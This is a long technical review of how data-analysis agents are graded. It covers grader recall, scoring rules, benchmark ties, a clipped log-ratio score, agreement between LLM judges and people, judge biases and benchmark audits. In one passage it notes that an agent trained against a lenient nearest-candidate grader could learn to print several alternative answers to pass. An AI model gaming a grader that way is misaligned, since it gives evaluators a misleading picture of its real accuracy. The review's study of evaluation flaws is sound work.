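All the recall figures rest on the judgments of one annotator, who could see the automated grades during a first pass through short excerpts. The annotator then read the full transcripts and changed 17 of the 153 initial judgments, so the second pass did more than confirm the first. Still, an annotator who knows that a grader accepted an answer may search less carefully for reasons to reject it, which matters most for the finding of no false positives.

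The shared tolerance also makes that finding less impressive. If the strict grader extracts the right number and accepts it at 2%, the annotator's 3% rule must also accept it. The mortgage question asked for an answer to the nearest hundredth, so a teacher would mark 0.60 wrong when the answer is 0.61, but it is only 1.6% too low and would pass all three checks. In the Poisson task, 4.3 is 2.3% too low, so the strict grader would reject it while the lenient grader and the annotator would accept it. Some of the strict grader's ten misses could come from this difference in tolerance rather than from parser errors.

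Choosing the nearest candidate gives the agent up to three guesses. In a task about drone blades, the agent failed because it reported a p-value of 0.006 from a one-sided test, while the reference was 0.012, from a two-sided test. If it had printed both values in the same passage, the strict grader would have picked 0.012 and passed the agent, whichever value it recommended. The nearest-candidate rule caused no false positives in the 153 tasks, but training an agent with this grader could teach it to list alternatives. The rule may also explain part of the keyword parser's advantage, since the last-number parser supplies only one candidate.

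The lenient grader's 97% is for the whole procedure, in which GPT-4o mini judged only the answers that the strict grader had rejected. Only 10 of those answers were correct, and GPT-4o mini accepted 8 of them. With so few cases, its true recall on difficult outputs could be anywhere from about 44% to 97%. It also comes from the same company as the models that ran LAMBDA, so it may share some of their mistakes.

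The labels record only whether the agent's number agrees with the reference. The drone-blade question hypothesized that the better blades pass inspection more often, so a one-sided test is defensible, yet 0.006 is among the 81 answers counted as wrong. Finding a number in the paragraph about Turin would be only a small part of the problem.

### Whole question sets and individual questions

Even when graders agree on every answer, the score depends on how a benchmark combines the verdicts. Hasegawa and colleagues report two averages for their questions about government data. Of their 211 question sets, 95 contain a single question, and 116 contain several that build on one another, for 414 questions in all. "Whole" accuracy counts a set as correct only if every answer in it is correct, and "individual" accuracy is the share of the 414 questions answered correctly. With the benchmark's own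 agent software, the results for six models were:

| Model | Whole | Individual |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.3% | 50.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.9% | 53.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 34.8% | 48.9% |
| GPT-4o | 27.0% | 39.1% |
| Qwen3-30B | 19.9% | 30.9% |
| Devstral-Small | 18.6% | 31.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash leads by about one set when only whole sets count, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers 13 more individual questions correctly. Qwen3-30B and Devstral-Small also swap places between the two measures. Both rankings are valid, but a lead of one set in 211 is too small to justify choosing one model over another.

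These figures also give a rough test of whether errors within a set are independent. The sets with several questions contain 2.75 on average. If Gemini 2.5 Flash had a 50.2% chance of answering each question correctly, independently of the others, it would complete a little over 30% of all sets. If its errors within a set always coincided, it would complete 50.2%. It actually completed 39.3%, about halfway between the two.

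Later questions in a set also depend on earlier answers. Hasegawa and colleagues attributed 8.7% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's errors to sound logic applied to a wrong result from an earlier turn. Individual accuracy gives partial credit, but it can count one early mistake as three or four wrong answers, whereas whole accuracy counts it as one wrong set.

The averages also differ because 45% of the sets contain a single question, but these make up only 23% of the individual questions. Llama 3.1 8B, running without the agent software, scored 1.9% on whole sets and 1.7% on individual questions, so its score was higher under the apparently stricter rule. To isolate the effect of partial credit, a benchmark could score each set by the fraction of its questions answered correctly and then average over the sets.

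### Ties from pass/fail grades and caps

Some scoring rules make good agents look the same. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs from eight benchmarks to find out how often this happens. They sorted agents into tiers by going down the ranking and starting a new tier whenever an agent was significantly worse than the current tier's leader. More tiers mean the benchmark distinguishes more agents.

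A pass/fail grade provides very little information per task, so it takes many tasks to separate agents of similar ability. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software, the top ten agents are within 3.6 percentage points of one another and form a single tier. A difference has to be about 6.3 points for the significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Grading errors make the order even less certain. For the median agent, stronger tests reject 17.7% of the repairs that had passed. Regrading all the agents with these tests reverses 8 of the 18 neighbouring pairs in the ranking that weren't exactly tied. Deleting the same share of passes at random reverses about as many pairs, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise.

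Models can also tie because a grade gives no credit for exceeding a reference. ALE-Bench consists of 40 programming contests in which a solution can always be improved, and its official score places the top ten models in three tiers. When Dong and colleagues graded the same runs pass/fail against the median human contestant, all ten models fell into one tier. Nearly half of the runs beat that contestant and received the same grade, whatever their margin.

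They scored runs from several benchmarks in three ways: pass/fail, partial credit capped at the reference, and partial credit that continues above it.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Tiers, pass/fail | Tiers, capped credit | Tiers, credit above the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlgoTune (faster numerical code) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
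| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (Kaggle competitions) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Capping credit at the median human's score doesn't help on ALE-Bench because the best models usually exceed that score already. DA-Code sets a higher cap, at the best known solution, so fewer agents will reach it.

The most relevant row for data-science agents is MLE-bench, where the uncapped score is finer than medals but separates the models less well. Medals divide the top ten into four tiers, while the uncapped score divides them into three. The models were also compared on an index that is near 0 when the top five are clearly separated and near 1 when their differences are within the noise. The index is 0.10 with medals and 0.73 with the uncapped score. Dong and colleagues attribute the uncapped score's worse result to extreme values in Kaggle's metrics. Giving credit for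 results above the reference helps mainly when many agents exceed it, which may happen on MLE-bench as medal rates rise.

An obvious alternative is to set a higher passing score. On ALE-Bench, requiring agents to match the contest winner splits the top ten models released since the start of 2026 into two tiers. But 89% of earlier models then score zero on every task, so the benchmark can no longer measure progress from older models to newer ones.

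### The clipped log-ratio score

Dong and colleagues propose a score that keeps rising above the reference. It applies to any positive quantity J, such as the speed of a program:

score = gate × min(3, max(0, log(J / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)))

The gate is 1 if the output passes a validity check and 0 otherwise. The baseline scores 0, the reference scores 1, and no task can score more than 3.

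Suppose the chain of bicycle shops has a database query that takes 80 seconds, and an expert has rewritten it to take 20. The original query has a baseline speed of 1, the expert's version has a reference speed of 4, and several agents try to do better.

| Agent's query time | Speed | Pass/fail at the reference | Linear score | Clipped log-ratio score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
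| 40 seconds | 2 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.5 |
| 20 seconds | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 16 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1 second | 80 | 1 | 26.3 | 3 |

Pass/fail grading gives the last three queries the same score. The linear score, (speed − 1) / (4 − 1), distinguishes them, but the one-second query scores so high that it would dominate an average over many tasks. The log-ratio for that query is log 80 / log 4 = 3.16, which the clip reduces to 3. If the five-second query returned the wrong rows, it would fail the gate and score 0.

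The logarithm follows from two requirements. Changing the unit of measurement shouldn't change the score, so the score can depend only on the ratio x = J / baseline. And improvements should add up, so that doubling the speed twice earns twice the credit of doubling it once. In symbols:

f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

This gives f(4) = 2 × f(2) and f(8) = 3 × f(2). The only continuous functions that satisfy the rule for all positive x and y are f(x) = k × log x. Setting k = 1 / log(reference / baseline) makes the reference score 1.

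The log-ratio for the 40-second query is 0.5 whether the query is measured by time or by speed, while its linear score is 0.67 by time and 0.33 by speed. The log-ratio would also solve the problem with the sales forecast, where the baseline error was €40,000, the best error €10,000 and the agent's error €16,000. The normalised score there was 0.80, or 0.90 if the errors were squared. The log-ratio is log(40/16) / log(40/10) = 0.66 in both cases.

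However, the method only works for quantities with a natural zero, where ratios are meaningful. For example, an AUC of 0.80 isn't twice as good as one of 0.40, which is worse than guessing. For Kaggle metrics, Dong and colleagues recommend the linear score with the same floor and clip, which is effectively DSBench's RPG capped at 3 per competition.

Treating equal ratios as equally valuable is also a choice. Cutting a query from 80 seconds to 40 gets the same score as cutting one from 2 seconds to 1, though it saves the user 40 seconds instead of one. A company that pays for computing time by the second might prefer a score that is linear in time.

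The reference has to be strong and well above the baseline. If the expert had made the query only 0.1% faster, an agent that made it 0.3% faster would get the maximum score of 3. Dong and colleagues would exclude such tasks and replace any reference that agents often beat by a wide margin. They call the limit of 3 a convention, and it affects only 4% of runs on ALE-Bench. On that benchmark, the clipped score's ranking of the newer models agrees with the contest's human rating system about as well as the pass/fail ranking does (rank correlations of 0.94 and 0.91), so the extra tiers don't seem to make the order less sensible.

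A small experiment on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work at a command line, shows that solutions that pass the same test can perform very differently. Dong and colleagues took 13 tasks whose tests compare a measured quantity with a threshold, and changed the tests only so that they printed the quantity. Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro tied on passes. All their runs passed a portfolio-optimisation task, but Opus 5's programs had a median speedup of 10.9, while the others' had 1.3, about the same as the reference solution. Opus 5's unclipped log-ratio (its log speedup divided by the reference's) would be about 9, which suggests that the reference was weak. Each model made only three attempts per task, so the experiment is better evidence about the tests than about which model is best.

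Many outputs have no comparable quantity to measure. A sales table is either right or wrong, and Dong and colleagues note that reports graded by rubric have neither a simple validity check nor a single quantity to improve. A benchmark could still report cost alongside accuracy for a table, and they recommend keeping cost as a separate figure.

### A vendor's exam with four perfect scores

Plotly, which sells data-analysis software, uses its own exam to recommend models to customers. Plotly's *Two Years of LLM Progress on Data Analysis* reports results for 71 models on the exam's 43 questions. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o passed 20. No model passed more than 38 until GPT-5.6 Sol reached 39 in July 2026. By mid-November, four models had answered every question correctly: Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

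The four models with perfect scores may not be equally good. A model that passes 43 out of 43 could have a true success rate as low as 93% on similar questions, at 95% confidence. Plotly gives each model one run, and its *Particle-1 Benchmark Results for Data Analysis* reports that scores moved by up to three points when Plotly repeated runs of other models. A model that scored 40 could therefore match one of the four if the runs were repeated.

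The exam also has few questions that distinguish strong models. GPT-5.2 had already passed all 20 ordinary analysis questions, 5 ambiguous ones and 5 impossible requests in December 2025. The remaining 13 questions cover data quality, statistical traps and patterns that Plotly hid in the data. GPT-5.2 passed 7 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 9 and GPT-6.1 Sol passed all 13. Adding more questions like the first 30 would raise every model's score but do little to separate the strongest ones.

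Models with the same score can differ in cost. Particle-1 (a startup's modified version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra each passed 40 questions, but a full run cost $0.35 with Particle-1 and $1.31 with GPT-6.1 Terra.

Particle-1's three failures show that some of these questions need more than a comparison of numbers. In an audit of a table, it warned against trusting certain rows because of an apparent contradiction that other data in the file explained. Asked why some wind farms underperformed, it found the relevant signal but attributed it to a reporting error. Asked for anything unusual in a set of alarm logs, it found several real oddities but missed the one that Plotly had planted.

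## Agreement between language-model judges and people on reports, insights and charts

In Zheng and Hsu's experiment, a grader that fell back on GPT-4o mini accepted 97% of the correct numbers. Reports are harder to judge, because one with correct numbers can still be badly argued, and people may disagree about how good it is. A fair judge should therefore agree with people about as well as they agree with one another. Measuring this requires at least two people to grade the same reports without seeing each other's marks or the judge's. Of the four data-analysis studies below that report figures, only one gives a separate figure for agreement between people.

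### Forty student projects

Hughes and Alexander (2026) graded whole projects in *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*. They started with 40 projects from an upper-year undergraduate assignment at the University of Toronto. Each student had chosen a dataset from the city's open-data site, written scripts to download, clean and test it, and written a short paper about it. After releasing the final grades, Hughes and Alexander asked for permission. They removed names and email addresses, and translated projects written in R into Python with as few changes as possible.

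Two experts graded each project independently, using a rubric with 17 categories worth 45 points.

| Group | Points | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 9 | Workflow and documentation (5), tests of the data (3), author, date and link to the code (1) |
| Presentation | 10 | Title (2), abstract (4), introduction (4) |
| Analysis | 10 | Measurement (2), data (4), discussion (4) |
| Graphs | 8 | Summary table (2), figures (4), captions (2) |
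| Referencing | 4 | References (2), cross-references (1), Python cited (1) |
| Writing | 4 | Professional style (3), no words from a banned list (1) |

The rubric describes what earns each score. Under "measurement", for example, a student must explain how something in the real world became an entry in the dataset. A thorough and specific explanation earns 2 points, some explanation earns 1, and little or none earns 0. When the experts disagreed, they settled on a mark through discussion and added detail to the rubric. That probably made the final marks more reliable, but the paper doesn't report how often they disagreed at first.

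Hughes and Alexander used the experts' marks to develop an automated grader based on Claude Sonnet 4.5. It grades one category at a time using only the relevant material, such as the scripts for reproducibility or images of the finished pages for figures. They prompted the model to apply publication-level standards and to give the lower mark if it can't decide between two. To calibrate the grader, they split the student projects into a training set and a test set, compared its marks on the training set with the experts', and changed the prompts and settings where the two differed.

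They report that the grader's total came within 10% of the experts' total, with no substantial difference in any category. However, the final check covered all 40 projects, including those used for calibration, so the grader would probably be less accurate on new student work.

GPT-5.2 also graded the 40 projects. Its marks had a correlation of 0.85 with Sonnet 4.5's, so the two models mostly agreed on which projects were better. But Sonnet 4.5 gave 25.4 points on average and GPT-5.2 gave 20.3, a constant difference that correlation doesn't measure. At most one of these averages can be within 10% of the experts' average. Sonnet 4.5's is that close only if the experts averaged at least 23.1, and GPT-5.2's only if they averaged at most 22.6.

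### From student work to model work

Hughes and Alexander then had Sonnet 4.5 grade five projects from each of seven models, three times each. The models had more help than the students, since the models chose from three datasets instead of the whole site and worked through nine separate steps.

| Model | Average points, of 45 | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38 | 85% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37 | 82% |
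| Gemini 3 Flash | 35 | 78% |
| Grok-4 | 31 | 70% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27 | 59% |
| Llama 4 | 23 | 51% |
| GPT-4o | 15 | 32% |

The boundary between a B+ and an A− for students is 80%, or 36 points, and Hughes and Alexander conclude that the three best models work at about the level of a good undergraduate. But that boundary applies to marks given by people, and the models' marks come from Sonnet 4.5. When Sonnet 4.5 marks both, Opus 4.6 scores about 13 points above the average student project, and even Gemini 3 Pro scores slightly above it. Using the same grader removes the effect of its general strictness only if it is equally strict with students and models.

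The study doesn't test whether the grader agrees with people on the models' papers, because people graded only the student projects. There is some reason to doubt that it does. Hughes and Alexander found that the models' abstracts, introductions and discussions were not badly written but communicated little. A grader calibrated on student papers may not mark down fluent prose with little content. If it gave Opus 4.6 one point too many for each of the abstract, introduction, data section and discussion, the correct total would be 34, below the A− boundary.

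A miscalibrated grader probably doesn't explain the large differences, such as the 23 points between Opus 4.6 and GPT-4o, some of whose papers didn't display properly. It could explain the single point between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, and Hughes and Alexander themselves treat the order as indicative. The two experts could settle the question by grading the 35 model projects blind, mixed in with student projects.

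### Checkable facts and quality

Lei and colleagues had experts grade 300 DAComp reports from eight models, covering more than 7,000 rubric items, and compare reports with the baselines in 600 pairs. They measured agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. If a person rates a report "better" than the baseline, a judge's rating of "worse" is penalised four times as heavily as a rating of "same".

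| What was graded | Between people | Between people and Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric items | 0.906 | 0.834 |
| Charts | 0.753 | 0.735 |
| Depth of analysis | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Readability | 0.601 | 0.604 |

The judge agrees with people more on the rubric items, many of which specify an expected number, than on readability. Agreement between people is just as clearly lower on readability. Compared with a second person, the judge does about as well on readability and depth, and falls furthest short on the rubric items. This may be surprising, since judging style seems harder for a machine than checking facts.

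The readability result may still make the judge look better than it is, because the paper doesn't make clear whether it compared the judge with individual annotators or with a consensus. A consensus is less noisy than one person's opinion, so a judge only as good as a typical annotator should agree with the consensus more often than two annotators agree with each other.

In *TimeSage-EV*, Yao, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash as a judge of reports about new official data, such as monthly figures on crops or air travel. They sampled 300 outputs from GPT-5.4. An annotator labelled each one from the question, the reference and the agent's answer, using the same labels as the judge. The last column below gives chance agreement, calculated from the kappa formula.

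| Criterion | What the judge decides | Agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Whether the report conveys each key point | 94.5% | 0.882 | 53% |
| Faithfulness | Whether the sources support each claim | 98.4% | 0.917 | 81% |
| Quality | Whether the report has the required features and avoids the forbidden ones | 76.0% | 0.665 | 28% |

Agreement is again lowest on quality, even though the judge works from a list of features instead of giving an overall impression. The kappa of 0.665 is hard to interpret because, with a simple agreement rate of 76%, it implies chance agreement of about 28%. GPT-5.4 averaged about 91 out of 100 for quality, so most features must have been present and chance agreement should have been far higher. A weighted kappa might explain the mismatch, but the simple agreement rate is safer to rely on.

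The faithfulness result has a different weakness. The judging model first breaks the report into at most ten claims, which the person and the judge then label. If the list omits a false statement, the omission doesn't lower their agreement. One of the paper's examples also suggests that the judge can miss an obvious error. The question was about the April 2024 crop release, but the agent wrote about March 2026. The judge gave the report 100 for faithfulness and credited it with naming the release month. Unless the example mixes up two runs, the judge checked that the report named a month but not that it was the right one.

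Each output had only one human label, so there is no figure for agreement between people. GPT-5.4 also wrote all the sampled outputs, although the benchmark uses the judge to compare six models.

The third study, *StatABench* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), covers longer reports. Two agent programs, both running DeepSeek-V3, wrote complete reports on 30 open-ended problems from statistics and modelling competitions. Gemini 3 Pro and human raters scored the reports on seven dimensions. The study measures agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which allows more than two raters.

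| Dimension | MathModelAgent, judge / people | Kappa | LLM-MM-Agent, judge / people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding of the model in theory | 52.5 / 52.0 | 0.698 | 59.0 / 56.7 | 0.652 |
| Grounding in the data | 56.5 / 55.0 | 0.579 | 39.5 / 39.7 | 0.688 |
| Grounding of the analysis | 70.0 / 69.0 | 0.542 | 59.0 / 58.0 | 0.319 |
| Structure | 71.5 / 69.7 | 0.465 | 34.0 / 32.7 | 0.535 |
| Treatment of bias | 77.0 / 74.7 | 0.284 | 54.0 / 51.7 | 0.489 |
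| Innovativeness | 14.5 / 20.7 | 0.228 | 65.5 / 63.3 | 0.359 |
| Practical and scientific validity | 91.0 / 87.2 | 0.092 | 69.0 / 66.3 | 0.520 |
| Average | 61.9 / 61.2 | 0.413 | 54.3 / 52.6 | 0.509 |

Raters agree most about whether the model and the use of data are well grounded, and much less about innovativeness. Agreement on practical validity differs widely between the two programs, with a kappa of 0.092 for one and 0.520 for the other.

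That very low kappa may partly reflect the method. Zhu and colleagues sort scores into 12 bins and count any two different bins as complete disagreement. Scores of 90 and 95 fall into different bins, so they are treated as disagreeing as much as scores of 10 and 95. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all scores are high. It also changes with the number of bins: for MathModelAgent's structure scores, it is 0.60 with 10 bins and 0.39 with 16.

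These kappas also count the judge as a fourth rater alongside the three people, which makes six pairs of raters. If the three people always agreed with each other and the judge never agreed with them, half the pairs would still agree.

Zhu and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Pro as the judge because its average kappa was 0.509, against 0.249 for GPT-5 and 0.193 for Grok-4. They also report the figures behind that choice as validation for LLM-MM-Agent. The kappa of 0.413 for MathModelAgent is probably a better guide to how well Gemini 3 Pro does on new reports, because MathModelAgent's ratings don't appear in the comparison of judges.

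*DSAEval* offers less evidence of agreement. It chose its judges because their scores appeared to match human evaluation closely, but the main text gives no coefficient for that match. High agreement on DAComp's rubric items isn't good evidence that judges and people would agree on DSAEval's much broader ratings.

### Consistency and validity

A judge that gives a report the same score every time can still be wrong about it. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) measured consistency and accuracy separately. GPT-2, a small, very old language model, wrote 300 responses to 100 questions on facts, instructions, mathematics, reasoning and writing. Two small models that run on a local computer judged each response three times. Nine people also scored each response, from 0 to 100, without seeing the judges' scores.

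| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Identical score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Average standard deviation between runs, in points | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Correlation with people's average score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average size of the error, in points | 27.7 | 18.6 |
| Average score minus people's average, in points | +23.0 | +9.5 |

Llama is more consistent than the other judge but less accurate. Its scores vary by a fraction of a point between runs and differ from people's by nearly 28 points on average. The two judges' scores also correlate more strongly with each other (0.531) than either set does with people's, so agreement between judges doesn't prove that they are accurate.

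Random noise can't explain the low correlations. Noise weakens a correlation according to a standard formula:

observed correlation = underlying correlation × √(reliability of the people's average × reliability of the judge)

Reliability is 1 when there is no noise. It was 0.996 for the people's average, and the judges' near-identical repeats imply that theirs is also close to 1. Llama's underlying correlation is therefore still about 0.28, and running Llama a hundred times would hardly improve the correlation.

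The study also suggests that factual criteria are not always easier to judge. Both judges did best on factual questions, with correlations of 0.592 for Llama and 0.678 for Qwen, and poorly on writing, with 0.156 and 0.132. But on mathematics, where answers are easy to check in principle, Llama's correlation was 0.026. The judges received no reference answers, so they had to solve each problem themselves. DAComp's rubric items are probably easier to judge partly because the rubric often includes the expected number.

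These exact figures don't apply to a strong judge reading a data analysis, because the judges were small and the median response was 77 characters long. The nine people's scores also had an average pairwise correlation of 0.967, which is unusually high for a task that includes writing. But DAComp shows the same difference between consistency and accuracy with stronger models. GPT-5's average score had a standard deviation of 0.16 points when Gemini 2.5 Flash graded the same reports eight times, but it changed by as much as 15 points when a different model was the judge.

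| Agent | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | GPT-4.1 as judge | Qwen 235B as judge | Qwen 30B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 56.14 | 63.37 | 71.57 | 53.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.46 | 50.98 | 55.48 | 35.70 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.16 | 50.61 | 54.58 | 41.44 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.84 | 21.77 | 23.81 | 18.30 |

### Position, length and self-preference

Position bias is a systematic error in which a judge favours a report because it comes first or second in the prompt. It matters most when a judge compares two reports, as in DAComp's comparisons with five baselines. Suppose an agent's report is as good as the baselines but always appears in the favoured position, so the judge prefers it 60% of the time and never calls a tie. Its expected comparison score would be 0.30, compared with 0.19 if the judge chose at random, which would add nearly 5 points out of 100 to the final score. A benchmark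 can largely remove the effect by having the judge compare each pair in both orders and counting a win only if the same report wins both times. Grading each report on its own also avoids the bias, but the order of the criteria may still have an effect, so Hughes and Alexander grade each category separately.

Length bias is the tendency to score longer answers higher than they deserve. It is hard to isolate because longer answers may actually be better. In Tiwari's study, length correlated weakly with people's scores (0.159), more weakly with Llama's (0.091) and slightly negatively with Qwen's (−0.108). Controlling for length changed Llama's correlation with people from 0.275 to 0.265 and Qwen's from 0.340 to 0.364, so length wasn't the main cause of the disagreement. But no response was longer than 365 characters, so a judge could still overrate a padded ten-page report. A long rubric adds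 to this risk because each extra paragraph may satisfy another item.

Lei and colleagues checked for self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own output or that of related models, by changing the judge. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept its rank under GPT-4.1. The size of its lead is a more sensitive test, and its lead over DeepSeek-V3.1 was 0.30 points under Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.37 under GPT-4.1, so the Gemini judge doesn't seem to favour it. Similarly, replacing Gemini 2.5 Flash with Qwen 235B raised the scores of six agents by 15 to 17 points but raised the score of Qwen3-235B, a close relative of the new judge, by only 5. This smaller rise may be because very weak reports gain less from a lenient judge, but there is no sign of favouritism.

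The check in the student-project study is weaker. Sonnet 4.5 comes from the same company as Opus 4.6, the model it ranked first. Hughes and Alexander cite GPT-5.2's similar ranking of the student projects as reassurance, but neither company's models wrote those projects, so the rankings can't show whether either judge favors its own company's models. GPT-5.2's marks for the model projects could show this. The paper lists a cost of $36.05 for that grading but reports only Sonnet 4.5's marks.

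A judge could also rank models fairly but undervalue human work, which would be a serious problem for a benchmark that uses a judge to decide whether an agent's report is as good as an analyst's. Removing the authors' names may not help, because a model that writes and grades by the same standards will probably rate writing like its own highly, even if it doesn't recognise its own work.

### High agreement and a wrong ranking

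A judge can agree with people on nearly every output and still rank two agents in the wrong order. Suppose two agents each write 100 paragraphs for the bicycle chain, and the judge rates the second agent's style as easier to follow.

| | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs people accept | 70 | 66 |
| Good paragraphs the judge rejects | 5 | 0 |
| Bad paragraphs the judge accepts | 0 | 5 |
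| Paragraphs the judge accepts | 65 | 71 |

The judge agrees with people on 190 of the 200 paragraphs (95%), and its kappa is 0.885, slightly higher than the kappa for coverage in TimeSage-EV. It also accepts the same total number of paragraphs as people do, 136. But it reverses the order of the two agents, because all ten of its errors either lower the first agent's score or raise the second's. If the errors had been spread evenly over both agents and in both directions, the first agent would have kept its lead.

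A less accurate judge can also get the ranking right. In Lei and colleagues' study, the weakest judge, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, had a kappa of only 0.680 on rubric items, but its rubric scores put the eight models in the same order as people's scores did. Errors on thousands of items partly cancel out, and these models were far apart in quality. The judge was less dependable when two models were close. In total score, it put DeepSeek-V3.1 nearly 6 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the other judges put Gemini slightly ahead.

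A correct ranking is therefore strong evidence that a judge is reliable only if some of the agents are close in ability. In another of Zhu and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3 Pro scored a large model above a clearly weaker one on all seven dimensions, with scores averaged over three tasks. The p-value, 0.016, is the lowest the statistical test can produce with seven pairs, but it doesn't show that the judge could separate two models of similar ability.

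### Repeated judging and mixed judges

Whether averaging helps depends on the kind of error. A judge's score for a report can be written as:

judge's score = people's score + error shared by all judges + error specific to this judge + random error

Averaging over several judges from different families, with several runs of each, divides the variance of the random error by the total number of runs. It divides the variance of the judge-specific error only by the number of judges, assuming these errors are independent. It doesn't reduce the shared error.

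Repeated runs help when two agents are nearly tied. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads DeepSeek-V3.1 by 0.30 points under DAComp's usual judge, and each score has a standard deviation of 0.22 between runs. If the true gap is 0.30 points under that judge, a single run would reverse the order about one time in six, and an average of eight runs about one time in 300. Repeats are much less useful in the student-project study. Sonnet 4.5's marks for a student project vary by about 0.9 points between runs. Averaging three runs reduces this to about 0.5, but Sonnet 4.5's average still differs from GPT-5.2's by 5.1 points.

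Mixing judge families is most useful against errors that favour particular agents, because a judge that is equally strict with every agent doesn't change the ranking. DSAEval averages the scores of one judge from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. If each judge gave its own company's agents 0.2 points too many, those agents would gain 0.1 points in the average. The comparison between the two companies' agents would still be fair, but agents from other companies would be at a disadvantage.

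Even a small preference for models from the judge's own company could affect DSAEval's ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with 8.164 points and GPT-5.2 second with 7.713, just ahead of Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash with 7.644. A bonus of 0.14 points from the OpenAI judge alone would explain GPT-5.2's lead over MiMo. There is no direct evidence of such a bonus, but using a judge from a company with no agents in the comparison would remove the doubt. DSAEval tried a third judge, Doubao Seed 1.8, but dropped it because it gave nearly everything a high score. Including it would have shifted every agent's average by roughly the same amount.

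Errors that all judges share are the hardest to find, because the judges will agree with one another. If every available model overrates fluent writing with little content, the average score from ten of them will still be too high. The only way to detect such errors is to have people grade a sample of reports from every agent being compared.

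## Audits of wrong verdicts and wrong reference answers

A grader may reject an output that a person would accept because the grader is faulty, the task can be read in two ways, or the reference answer is wrong. The purpose of an audit is to find the cause of each such error so that the benchmark's maintainers know what to fix.

### From a doubtful verdict to a repair

Auditors can start from a sample of verdicts, usually rejections, and read what the agent did. They can also inspect the benchmark task by task without running any agent. Either way, they look for conflicts among the instruction, the data, the reference answer and the checker (the program or judge that grades the output).

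Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, had language models audit ScienceAgentBench, a set of 102 scientific data-analysis tasks. The benchmark's creators confirmed 12 of the reported defects. One task required the agent to analyse a heart recording in one file, but the reference solution read a different file. Another required the agent to list drugs in SMILES, a text notation for molecular structure. The checker searched for a drug's ordinary name, so an agent that followed the instruction would fail. In both tasks, neither the instruction nor the code looks wrong on its own, which may be why several rounds of human review missed the defects.

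Reference answers can be wrong too. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* examines a tax benchmark in which the form requires a zero wherever a certain subtraction gives a negative result. The program that generated the reference answers left out this step, so one of them showed a refund of $387 for somebody who owed $703. Restoring the step changed 27 of the 300 reference answers.

Whether a defect is attributed to the instruction or the reference answer is partly a matter of convention. If the reference includes a step missing from the instruction, either could be at fault. Tu and colleagues blame the instruction by default, because people who build a benchmark tend to leave out choices that seem obvious to them. They also count several symptoms as one defect if a single fix would remove them all. Other auditors count differently, so totals from different audits are hard to compare.

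Auditors who repair only the reference answer or the checker can regrade the agents' saved outputs, but if they reword the instruction, they have to run the agents again because the old outputs answer a different question. For the legal test whose scorer deleted decimal points, re-scoring the outputs with a corrected scorer raised the acceptance rate by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models.

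Re-scoring can also introduce errors. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) describes a newer grader that misread four files of saved runs and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without printing an error. On one leaderboard, an agent trailed another by 13 points because about half of its runs never triggered grading and counted as failures. Liu recommends publishing the share of runs that the grader scored, and comparing old and new verdicts publicly whenever the grader changes.

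### The 660 rejected columns in ELT-Bench

*ELT-Bench-Verified* audits ELT-Bench, a benchmark of 100 tasks in which an agent builds data pipelines. The agent first copies data from databases, web services and files into a warehouse, then writes SQL to turn the data into the requested tables. Each of these 203 tables counts as correct only if all its columns match the reference.

In the original evaluation, the agent program SWE-Agent got 2 of the 203 tables right with Claude Sonnet 3.5. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it got 46 right, or 22.66%. The auditors suspected that the benchmark was lowering the score, because the best systems scored above 80% on the related task of writing single SQL queries.

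The upgraded agent loaded the data in 96 tasks and passed the second stage completely in 9 of them. In another 6, it stopped before creating the tables. The audit covers the remaining 81, in which 660 columns didn't match the reference.

Claude Opus 4.5 examined these columns first. It could see the agent's SQL, the source data and the reference values, and it tried different queries until one reproduced the reference exactly. It found a matching query for 630 columns, and comparing that query with the agent's showed where the two diverged. For the other 30, it found no reasonable query that gave the reference values. A data engineer then reviewed the analyses and put each column in one of 14 categories. Six are mistakes by the agent, six are equivalent answers that the checker rejects for different reasons, and the other two are ambiguous descriptions and wrong references.

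| Source of the mismatch | Category | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Flawed SQL logic | 221 | 33.5% |
| Agent | Wrong way of joining tables | 157 | 23.8% |
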